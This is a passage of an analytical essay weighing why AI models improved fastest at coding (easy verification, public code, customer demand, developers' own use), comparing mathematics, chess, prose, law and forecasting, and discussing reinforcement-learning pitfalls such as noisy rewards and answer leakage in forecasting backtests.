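The next two years should also test the timing. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for ways to open up a much bigger market beyond coding. Anthropic says its targets now include financial services, healthcare, life sciences and manufacturing. If revenue steers training, laboratories should shift their purchases of data and training environments towards these fields, and progress there should speed up about one model generation later. A slump in coding sales would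 be a less clear signal, since a laboratory losing coding customers to a rival may respond by working harder on code.

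## How developers' own use feeds back into their models

Laboratories would have a reason to improve their models' programming even if no customer paid for it, because programming is much of what their own staff do. Dario Amodei made this argument in a November 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He expected AI to take longer to change skills that are far from the people who build it, such as farming, whereas a large share of the employees at Anthropic and its rivals write code. He also gave the verification explanation, that a model can run the code it writes and see the result.

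In the same interview, Amodei noted that the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months. He guessed that it would reach about 90% in another year, or perhaps less. Fifteen months later the best score was 80.9%, close to the ceiling set by the benchmark's faulty tests. His forecast was good, but it can't show which of his two reasons was right, because either one would lead to fast progress.

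Own use could widen coding's lead through the judgement of staff, the records of their work and the wish to speed up research.

### Staff as judges

Claude Code began as an internal tool that Anthropic's engineers used before the company released it in February 2025. It had no paying customers then, so customer demand could have influenced it only through Anthropic's hope of later sales.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work at the company changed. Until 2023 people wrote the code and documents themselves. Over the next two years they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the results into their editors. Then agents began to edit whole files, and by mid-2026 they were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. One employee quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* had not personally written any code for about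 five months.

Engineers who read this much AI-written code can judge qualities that tests miss. By Anthropic's account, Claude's code was somewhat worse than code its engineers wrote in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within the year. If so, code quality that tests measure poorly improved in about six months at a company whose staff had to work with that code. That would be good evidence that developers' own use improves their models. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and Karpathy was still complaining about bloated and brittle code in April 2026.

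Staff can also build tests from their company's past incidents. Anthropic checked whether an automated Claude reviewer would have caught the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat site, and found that it would have caught about a third. Anthropic could score the reviewer because it already knew which changes had caused the incidents, a record that outsiders could not have compiled.

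Another internal test measures how much Claude can speed up a piece of training code. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster a year later. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This skill is very easy to check because the code's running time determines the score, but countless other skills are also easy to check. Anthropic probably measured this one because its researchers need fast training code. A laboratory's own use of its models can therefore influence which checkable skills it works on, much as revenue can.

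### Records of daily work

When an engineer at an AI company uses a coding agent, the company can record the request, the agent's edits, the test results, the engineer's corrections and whether the change stayed in the codebase. Public repositories mostly lack this history. Anthropic allows itself to train on its own staff's records but doesn't say how much it does.

The supply of such records is growing quickly. Rai reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August. That is almost six agents for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, so people can't look closely at most of what the agents do. Corrections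 by skilled people are probably the most valuable part of the records, but they must make up only a small share of them.

Cursor, the maker of a programming editor, has published direct evidence that usage records can improve a model. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Cursor describes using people's reactions as the reward. In its worked example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

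0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the programmer accepts it, is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when a rejection is likely. Cursor released a version, collected a couple of hours of reactions, adjusted the model and repeated the process. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the gain came from interrupting them less often.

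That is an improvement, but a modest one compared with learning to fix harder bugs. The reward also measures whether a programmer accepted the code, and people sometimes accept code that turns out to be wrong.

Cursor's experiment is stronger evidence for training on usage in general than for training on a developer's own use. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, far more than a laboratory's staff could generate, and nearly all came from customers. If the number of reactions matters most, the company with the most users has the advantage, and the effect should be counted under demand. However, a laboratory's own engineers can explain exactly what went wrong, and the company can record their work without asking a customer's permission. No laboratory has published a comparison of models trained with and without its staff's records, so the size of their effect is unknown.

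### The motive to speed up research

Faster research helps every skill, so developers' desire for it doesn't by itself widen coding's lead. The lead widens only if managers value coding as a tool as well as a product, and so put more training effort into it.

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls using Claude to help develop its models "closing the loop", according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Claude already helps to run experiments, produce and process training data, carry out automated evaluations and safety audits, and write and review code. Anthropic credits the loop with improving its "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources, and considers this one of its largest structural advantages. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making the loop the core of the business plan, with a warning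 that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop.

Anthropic's internal use of Claude is also expensive. Rai reports that since April 2026 the value of this use has exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. The true expense is smaller, because running Claude costs Anthropic less than the price it charges. But when computing power is short, employees' use reduces how much the company can sell.

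Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its own work Claude does.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in the second quarter of 2026 | Over 90% in September 2026 |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times in the second quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times in the third quarter of 2026 |
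| Share of research and development that Claude "leads" | Almost none in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Share on which Claude "collaborates" | | About 90% in August 2026 |

The Korea Times' *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says* (2026) reports that Anthropic defines Claude as leading a task when it can do most of the work from start to finish after a general instruction, with people still supervising. The company counts it as collaborating when it does large pieces of the work under close direction.

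All these figures are Anthropic's own. Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits, or define a "contribution" to the code, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic concedes that outsiders have not verified several of its operating figures, and a high share helps it advertise Claude Code. The rise from 80% to 90% may also reflect a change in what the company counted. The 80% covered code merged into its products, and in the spring its managers already put the share above 90% when they included scripts and experimental code.

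In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026), people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

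### Whether AI progress has sped up

If faster coding greatly sped up model development, the effect should be visible by now. Anthropic's code per engineer rose 45-fold while its staff grew more than fivefold. If engineers stayed a constant share of the staff, the company was adding about 250 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic's models have not improved anything like 250 times as fast. In the spring, when its engineers were each producing 8 times as much code, Anthropic said their productivity had almost certainly risen by less than that. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the real figure was a little lower, and cites METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The jump from 8 to 45 times as much code within one quarter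 makes code volume look even less reliable as a measure of productivity.

Even a true gain in coding speed would shrink when spread across the whole of research. If f is the share of development time that goes on coding, and AI makes coding s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding takes half the time in AI research. Making coding 4 times as fast would make the whole process 1.6 times as fast. Making it 45 times as fast would raise that to only 1.96, and no improvement in coding alone could raise it above 2. The other half of the time goes to deciding which experiments to run, waiting for them to finish on a limited number of chips, and working out what the results mean. AI can help with some of this too, so the share of research that Claude leads is a better guide to future speed than the share of code it writes.

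Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, the company wrote that it could soon meet that threshold. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations of future models, not on current ones. By its own reckoning, then, writing over 90% of its code with AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress.

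Outside measurements also show no clear speedup from AI-written code. The doubling time of METR's software horizon seems to have shortened in 2024, but Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code then, so AI-written code can't have caused the change. Claude's share later rose above 80% with no clear further change in the trend.

The evidence against a recent speed-up is weaker. METR's 16-hour limit could hide an acceleration since the spring. Anthropic also warns that the data it uses to judge the pace arrives late, and that it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

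Timing also limits how much developers' own use of their models can explain AI's lead in coding. Staff could judge programs from the beginning, but own use produced large volumes of records and large savings in research time only from 2025 onwards, once agents could do long tasks. By then AI had been improving at software for years, so own use probably strengthened a lead that public code and easy checking had already created.

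### Skills that staff seldom use

If developers' own use drives improvement, models should improve early at tasks laboratory staff do every day, such as debugging, analysing data, running experiments and reading technical papers. Skills that staff seldom use, such as preparing a farm's accounts or planning a hospital's shifts, would improve later, under outside pressure. The laboratory would hear about faults in these skills from customers, who may not notice them or may stop using the product without reporting them.

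Daily use doesn't always bring quick progress, though. Researchers constantly decide which experiments are worth running, and a model that did this well would be very valuable. Yet people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and Forethought noted that good examples of this judgement are scarce. It may take months to learn whether an experiment was the right choice, and the reasons for choosing it often go unrecorded. Staff attention probably helps most where the work leaves usable records or the results come quickly.

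AI developers' staff are also doing a wider range of work. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, and it says they use Claude in sales and operations as well as research and engineering. Sales proposals, budgets and contract reviews are now everyday work there. If developers' own use drives progress, models should improve at these tasks faster now than they would have two years ago. Customers want help with the same tasks, so it is hard to tell whether progress comes from developers' own use or from customer demand.

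Comparing programming languages would separate the two better. AI laboratories write most of their code in Python. Large businesses also pay for a lot of work in Java, which has plenty of public code and good testing tools. If developers' own use matters much, models should be better at Python than at Java by more than the difference in public data explains, and that gap should have widened since 2025, when the laboratories began relying on their own agents.

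## Comparing skills to separate the causes

Comparing whole skills is useful for the same reason as comparing Python with Java, because they share some advantages and differ in others. Mathematics is as easy to check as code but brings in little money, while prose has plenty of text and users but no reliable test. One of coding's advantages can't be essential if a skill keeps pace without it, and it isn't enough by itself if a skill has it and still lags.

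The table rates six skills on the four proposed causes. Laboratories don't publish sales or staff use for each skill, so those two columns are rough judgements.

| Skill | Easy to check? | Public text | Sales | Laboratories' own use | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mostly | Very large | Large | Daily | Fast |
| Mathematics | Yes for answers, less so for proofs | Moderate | Small | Some | As fast as coding |
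| Chess | Yes | Large | Almost none | Almost none | Fast recently, from a low level |
| Prose | Hardly | Largest of all | Large | Daily | Uneven |
| Law | Partly | Large, but advice to clients is private | Moderate | Little | Modestly behind |
| Customer support | Partly | Small, since most records are private | Moderate | Little | Good on short written tasks |

No two of these skills differ in only one respect, so every comparison has confounds (other differences that could explain the result).

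### Mathematics

Mathematics is the best evidence that a skill can advance quickly without many paying customers. Mathematicians publish papers, textbooks and solved problems, but nothing on the scale of GitHub. Yet mathematics was keeping pace with software in METR's 2025 comparison and has advanced quickly since. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83% in July 2026, and OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra two months later.

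The main confound is prestige, because a laboratory will buy tasks and computing time to win an olympiad medal, just as it would to increase sales.

More people may also use AI for mathematics than sales suggest. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from consumer accounts up to July 2025. Mathematical calculation made up 3% of messages, compared with 4.2% for computer programming. Another 10.2% asked for tutoring or teaching, some of it presumably in mathematics. But many programmers use AI through other products, which the study did not cover.

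Mathematics therefore shows that laboratories can give a skill attention for reasons other than revenue. It can't show whether a checkable skill would improve without that attention. A better test of that would be a skill that is easy to check but no longer brings much prestige.

### Chess

Chess comes close to separating the causes. A chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, can grade a move almost instantly. The website Lichess alone has public records of about 5.2 billion games from 2013 to 2023, according to *UniMaia* (2026). But there is little commercial reason to train language models to play chess, because hardly anyone pays them to do it and computers beat the world champion decades ago.

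In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI confirmed part of Karpathy's account of how GPT-4 became good at chess. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written out as lists of moves, and OpenAI kept only games by players rated 1800 or higher, which is strong club level. The appendix doesn't give the number of games or compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

Two other findings complicate Karpathy's account. The same appendix shows that larger models solved more chess puzzles without extra training on puzzles, so GPT-4's size probably helped as well as its data. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also already a decent player; *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimated rating of about 1750.

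Some later models did much worse. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rates models on chess.com's scale, where the average player is rated 611. Only OpenAI's o3 beat that average. The two ratings come from different scales and tests, but the gap of more than 1,000 points is too large to ignore. Models that learn chess by reading games may lose some of the skill, or become unable to use it in conversation, when later training focuses on other things.

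Models have since improved quickly at chess. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 computer-generated positions, each with a single best move according to a chess engine. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. The Aggregate Digest lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 64% in July 2026. Five people with ratings from 1700 to 2400 scored between 40% and 75% on a slightly harder sample of 20 puzzles.

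The odds of a correct answer therefore rose from at most 0.67 to 1.78, a factor of at least 2.7 in seven months. METR's software horizon doubles every four months, which would multiply the odds of success on a software task of fixed length by about 2.9 over seven months, or by 1.7 with the shallower slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated. Chess skill improved about as fast as coding skill, though hardly anyone was paying for it. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ and Sol's score, based on 100 puzzles, has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points. Laboratories may have trained on chess without announcing it. If they didn't, the most likely explanation is that reasoning skills from other checkable tasks carried over.

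Language models still play far below the level they could reach. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe QUEEN, a model with about 4 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the leading models. They built it in four steps:

1. They connected the network of a chess engine, which outputs only moves and chances of winning, to a small general language model.
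2. They trained the connection on questions that a program could answer, such as which pieces could give check after a certain series of moves.
3. The model learned to explain positions by imitating GPT-5.6 Sol, after the researchers had discarded explanations that contained illegal moves or mistakes.
4. Over seven rounds, the model analysed the positions that its best candidate moves would lead to, combined these analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and trained on the result.

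QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. By the usual formula, QUEEN would take about 97% of the points in a long match against Sol.

The chess engine's network already played at a nearly superhuman level, so QUEEN mostly shows that a language model can draw on a specialist network's skill. But *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* also reports a rating of about 2630, on a different scale, for a language model trained on chess with no engine attached. Small research groups can evidently build much stronger players than the general models that laboratories sell. This fits Karpathy's advice to company founders, in the transcript of Sequoia Capital's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), that a field where results can be checked stays open to outsiders who do their own training,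 even when laboratories neglect it.

Chess therefore supports both parts of Karpathy's revised explanation. Being easy to check probably helped chess skill improve quickly without customers, but it remained hundreds of points below what direct training can achieve because laboratories gave it little attention.

### Prose

Prose has the text, customers and daily use by staff at AI labs that chess lacks. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing was the most common use of ChatGPT at work, at about 40% of work-related messages in July 2025, while programming made up a small share of messages overall. If the number of users determined which skills improved most, writing would have been well ahead of coding.

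More users don't necessarily bring in more revenue, though, because a programmer who runs agents all day can spend far more than someone who polishes a few emails. Also, about two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text the user supplied. Models do these jobs fairly well, and a reader can check the result against the original.

Original writing has improved less evenly. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a tool for storytellers, lists professional writers' complaints about models' prose, including repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext and predictable, moralising endings. Some of the evidence for these complaints dates from 2023 and 2024, and newer models seem to write better.

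Developers have no test suite for these faults. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) instead scored quality with a model trained on experts' preferences between pairs of passages, so the scores only estimate what experts like. One measure of how closely a passage follows from its context had an average correlation with the quality score of −0.106 for human writing and −0.076 for AI writing. A negative correlation is plausible, since the most expected continuation is often a cliché. But a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores, so a developer who rewarded less predictable writing would improve quality very little.

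Most of the instruction-following models in that study wrote more predictably than was best for quality. Their pretraining data included plenty of good prose, so later training may have moved them away from it. If later training damaged their coding in a similar way, developers would notice at once because tests would start to fail.

Training on better examples can help without an automatic check. *Fabula* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained leading models further on the works of particular authors. Judges with graduate-level training in creative writing then read short passages without knowing who or what had written them, and the models successfully imitated the authors' styles. The result counts against a strict version of the verification explanation, but it concerns short passages in existing styles, and writing a good novel in a new style is much harder.

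Laboratories' priorities are the biggest confound in comparing prose with coding. TechRadar reports that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked in January 2026 why GPT-5.2's writing was hard to read, he said, "I think we just screwed that up." He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Prose may therefore have lagged both because it is hard to check and because OpenAI neglected it.

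OpenAI made this choice even though writing was the most common use of its main product at work. A laboratory may prefer to spend on coding because coding customers pay more, or because the same effort produces larger and more visible gains there. Altman's remarks don't show which reason mattered. The ease of checking code would contribute to the second reason.

### Law and customer support

Law firms and companies with call centres both pay for AI, and a program can check part of the work in both. It can confirm that a cited case exists or that a customer received the right refund, but it can't easily check whether a legal argument is persuasive or whether the customer will come back with the same problem.

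In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the pass rate was 14 points lower for legal tasks than for office support, which includes customer service in US job statistics. Legal tasks were also longer, but adjusting for length at the rate the study found for computing tasks still leaves a gap of about 11 points.

Easier checking might explain the remaining gap, but so might stricter judges, harder subject matter or law firms' duty to keep their clients' documents private. A support centre can also record whether each conversation solved the problem, which provides training data as well as a check. Law and customer support are weak test cases because both are in the middle on most of the causes and nobody has published what laboratories spend on either.

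### Rating every job for RL

A more systematic test would rate many kinds of work on how well RL can teach them, then check whether progress follows the ratings. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) completed the first step by having an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from the US Department of Labor's catalogue.

The model first decided whether the task needed a physical body. If it did, as with 43.9% of tasks, the score was zero. The model then rated each of the other tasks from 1 to 10 on eight qualities:

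- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how similar one instance of the task is to the next
- how few linked decisions the task involves
- how frequent and specific the feedback is
- how easily software can operate the necessary tools
- whether the task produces something concrete to grade

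The index converts the average rating, S̄, to a scale from 0 to 100:

index = (S̄ − 1) / 9 × 100

A task with an average rating of 5.5 therefore scores 50. The ratings are meant to cover methods that developers could plausibly have within five years, including AI judges, so they reflect what RL may be able to teach in the future as well as what it can teach today.

Data entry scored highest of all occupations at 76, followed closely by proofreading and payroll work. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average of any broad group, at 56.1, compared with 53.2 for office support, 50.4 for business and finance and 7.6 for construction. Among tasks that don't need a body, similarity between instances (4.4) and verification (5.2) had the lowest average ratings.

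The ratings are consistent across AI models. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with two other models, the occupation scores correlated with one another at 0.965 or higher. This agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

Much of the agreement between the new index and other measures of AI's effect on jobs comes from both giving low scores to physical work such as dishwashing. The best-known measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Its main version has a correlation of 0.912 with the new index across all occupations, but only 0.379 when both cover just the tasks that don't need a body. For a version that uses human raters, the correlation falls from 0.854 to −0.102. The measures differ on office work because the older one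 is about whether AI can save time today, while the new one is about whether RL could teach the whole task. Editors and writers, for example, rank high on the older measure and low on the new one.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink did not test the index against actual progress, and they name a comparison with observed automation as a next step. If the index is right, models should improve faster at proofreading than at original writing. They should also do well at monitoring simulated power plants. That job scores high on the index but involves little text, so testing models on it would help separate the effect of easy checking from that of abundant data.

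Averaging the ratings may distort the results of such a test, because it treats the qualities as substitutes when some of them are requirements. A task rated 1 for verification and 9 for everything else averages 8 and has an index of 78, above every occupation in the study, yet RL could hardly teach a task whose results nobody can judge. Such extreme cases are probably rare, because the ratings mostly rise and fall together.

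### Why no single percentage exists

The same problem arises in dividing the credit for coding's lead. The causes are complementary, meaning that each has a larger effect when the others are present, so there is no single natural way to divide their combined effect among them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that easy verification multiplies the speed of progress by 4, abundant data by 2 and demand by 2. This example omits own use for brevity. Coding has all three advantages, so it improves 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as fast as a baseline skill that has none. The excess to explain is 16 − 1 = 15 times the baseline speed.

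There are two correct ways to calculate how much of the excess comes from verification, and they give different answers. Removing verification cuts speed from 16 to 4, a loss of 12, or 80% of the excess. Adding only verification to the baseline skill raises speed from 1 to 4, a gain of 3, or 20% of the excess.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of cooperation, is a compromise that averages what each cause adds across every possible order of adding them one at a time. Three causes have six possible orders. Verification comes first in two of them, adding 3 (from 1 to 4), second in two, adding 6 (from 2 to 8), and last in two, adding 12 (from 4 to 16). Its average contribution is 7, or 47% of the excess.

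| Method | Verification | Data | Demand | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cause from coding | 12 (80%) | 8 (53%) | 8 (53%) | 187% |
| Add the cause alone to the baseline | 3 (20%) | 1 (7%) | 1 (7%) | 33% |
| Average over all orders (Shapley value) | 7 (47%) | 4 (27%) | 4 (27%) | 100% |

The Shapley shares add up to 100%, but they don't predict the gain in any particular case, which depends on what the skill already has. A company that builds a good verifier for a skill with plenty of data and customers would get the gain of 12, while one that builds it for a skill with neither would get the gain of 3.

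Counting doublings gives another answer. A 16-fold increase is four doublings, and verification accounts for two of them, so its share is 50% regardless of which cause is counted first. This method works only if each cause multiplies progress by the same amount in every situation.

The causes affect one another. Customers' money pays for many of the tests that make coding easy to check. Suppose that without demand, verification would multiply progress by 2 instead of 4. Removing demand would then cut coding's speed from 16 to 4, the same loss as removing verification. Someone who counted the tests as part of verification would give the causes very different shares than someone who counted them as part of demand.

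Causes can also replace one another. NVIDIA's small model gained far more from imitating a stronger model's solutions than from practising against tests. If good examples can replace practice, losing verification would set a laboratory back less than multiplying the causes implies, as long as another laboratory still had verification.

### Before and after large-scale RL

The evidence does support a rough ranking of the causes, and the ranking changes around the end of 2024.

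Before then, public code probably contributed the most, because models learned to program mainly by predicting text. Large-scale RL had not started, coding revenue was small, and models couldn't yet do long tasks for laboratory staff. This ranking is more certain for coding skill than for coding's lead over other skills, because it isn't clear how far ahead coding was at the time.

Since then, verification has probably contributed the most to the faster pace. Mathematics has kept up with coding without comparable sales, and chess recently improved about as fast with little market. Prose has lagged despite abundant text and heavy use. DeepSeek's measurements before and after RL show a similar split.

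Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, gives a rough estimate of how much RL added overall. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. If progress without large-scale RL would have matched the slower rate, RL accounts for 8 of the 14 points, or 57%. This estimate could be too high because laboratories moved money and staff away from non-reasoning models, or too low if those models improved partly by training on answers from reasoning models. It also covers all the skills in the index, so it doesn't show how much of coding's lead comes from verification.

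Data remained necessary in this later period, since o3-mini's advantage over GPT-4o disappeared in programming languages with almost no public code.

Demand probably matters most in deciding which checkable skills labs train directly, and how much. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and QUEEN is the clearest sign of what happens when a skill is neglected, and OpenAI's admission about GPT-5.2 shows a lab sacrificing some of one skill to improve another. But demand can't fully explain rapid progress, since AI advanced in mathematics and chess without many buyers.

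Of the possible causes, laboratory staff's own use of a skill has the weakest support. Staff write prose every day as well as code, yet prose still lagged, and chess improved although they don't need it for their work. Their own use may have added to coding's lead since 2025, but customers and staff took up coding agents at about the same time, so the effect of staff use is hard to separate from that of customer demand.

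## When forecasting tools should improve, and how they have

Unlike legal work or prose, a forecast can be checked against an answer that nobody disputes. If a model gives an event a 70% chance, a program can score the forecast once the outcome is known, without judging the reasoning behind it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. But the outcome may take months to arrive, luck plays a large part in it, and the supply of events worth asking about is limited.

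### What each cause predicts

The table rates forecasting on the four proposed causes of coding's lead and gives the timing we would expect from each. It adds spillover because forecasting also draws on general skills such as reading, searching and arithmetic.

| Cause | Forecasting's position | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Objective outcomes, but slow, noisy and limited in number | Behind coding, with short questions improving first |
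| Public data | Plenty of news and statistics, few records of how good forecasters reasoned | Early success where past figures nearly settle the question |
| Demand | Growing, led by finance and prediction markets | Faster progress once the money arrives |
| Own use | Laboratory staff seldom need formal probabilities | Slow, except perhaps for forecasts about AI |
| Spillover | Draws on skills that developers train for other reasons | In step with general models, without special training |

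Verification and public data should both help tools forecast figures that agencies publish on a schedule, so accurate forecasts of those figures don't show which one is responsible. Demand and spillover are easier to tell apart, because if demand matters most, companies that spend heavily on forecasting should be well ahead of people who just use the latest general model.

### How noise slows learning

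Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says f. The expected Brier score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when f equals p. A model therefore gets its best average score by reporting the true chance.

Averages take a long time to show, though. Say the true chance is 0.70, and one forecaster says 0.70 while another says 0.60. If the event happens, they score 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster wins by 0.07. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.49 and 0.36, and the worse forecaster wins by 0.13. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question. The standard deviation of that advantage is about 0.092, nine times as large. For the gap to reach two standard errors, the forecasters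 need n independent questions, where:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / (f − p)²

Here n is about 340. A good unit test needs one run to tell a correct program from a faulty one.

Real questions are rarely independent, so the true requirement is higher. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 American presidential election. A system that assumed one winner would do very well or very badly on all of them. When many systems compete, the top one may rank first because an assumption it made happened to come true.

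The same noise affects each step of RL. Suppose the correct probability is 0.70, and in a group of 16 attempts, half forecast 0.70 and half forecast 0.60. If the event happens, subtracting the group's average gives the better attempts a weight of 0.035. If it doesn't, which is the case on 30% of such questions, their weight is −0.065, so training pushes the model away from the correct forecast nearly twice as hard as it otherwise pushes toward it. The average weight on the better attempts is only 0.005.

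A recipe designed for code can also teach a forecasting model to be overconfident. DeepSeek divides the weights by the group's standard deviation, which would turn both 0.035 and 0.065 into 1, so only the direction of the result counts. If the true chance were 0.55, then 0.60 would be the better forecast. Yet the attempts at 0.70 would score higher 55% of the time and receive an average weight of +0.10, so over many questions the model would learn to favor the more extreme forecast. Developers can leave out the division, but they have to notice the problem first. The problem doesn't arise when a task's tests return the same result every time.

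Real outcomes do have one advantage over AI judges, since their noise averages out and a judge's bias doesn't.

### Past questions and leaked answers

The quickest way to collect outcomes is to use resolved questions, whose answers are already known. Researchers give a model only the information available at a past date and ask it about later events, a method called backtesting. Start-ups use it to test changes to their systems. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how they can wipe a bot's memory and rerun the same questions with different instructions, which no human forecaster can do.

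Backtesting gives forecasting the fast, repeatable practice that coding has, but only if the model has no access to the outcomes. Leakage is any route by which the answer reaches the model, and Paleka and colleagues found several such routes in published work.

A model may remember more recent events than its developer states. The version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied knowing about anything later. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They concede it might have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

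Search engines also leak later information, even when researchers restrict results by date. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, and modern ranking systems favour what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside China had heard of until the pandemic.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is no, because the question could only have been settled by then if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another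 were trivial for a similar reason.

Writing new questions from old news articles introduces a different bias, because newspapers report what happened and seldom what didn't. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Simple classifiers with no knowledge of the events answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

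Careful dating removes much of the leakage. Researchers can restrict tests to questions that resolved after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. They can limit searches to a stored archive of news with reliable dates, and rank the results with software from the period or with simple word matching. They can also drop any question with a possible answer that couldn't have been confirmed by the date of the test. Each precaution leaves fewer questions or makes the search worse.

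Training on past questions also creates a leak that testing doesn't. Once a model has learned from a question about who won an election, that knowledge helps it answer a question about who won the earlier primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then always knows what happened just before each question, so it practises only short-range prediction. Paleka and colleagues say the ideal method would penalise memorising events while rewarding skill at forecasting them, but they don't claim to have one.

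### Training on real outcomes

Leakage is impossible if the event hasn't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an RL environment that applies this principle in a daily cycle without human help. The system writes new questions from a chosen set of sources, about 2,047 a day on average. The model researches each question and makes a prediction, and the system stores the whole attempt. When the event resolves, the system matches the outcome to the stored attempt, calculates the reward and updates the model.

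DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used at most about 333,000 questions, and *FutureWorld* could supply that many in roughly five and a half months. The delay before rewards arrive is harder to fix than the supply of questions. By the time a reward arrives, it applies to an attempt by an older version of the model, whereas the policy gradient assumes that the attempts came from the current version. Developers can reduce the mismatch by choosing events that resolve within days, but the model then practices only on near-term events.

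*FutureWorld* reports that this training improved the model's predictions over time, so late and noisy outcomes can work as a reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adds to the supply of questions in another way, by using news articles to generate ones with short written answers. These questions need safeguards against the news bias that Paleka and colleagues describe.

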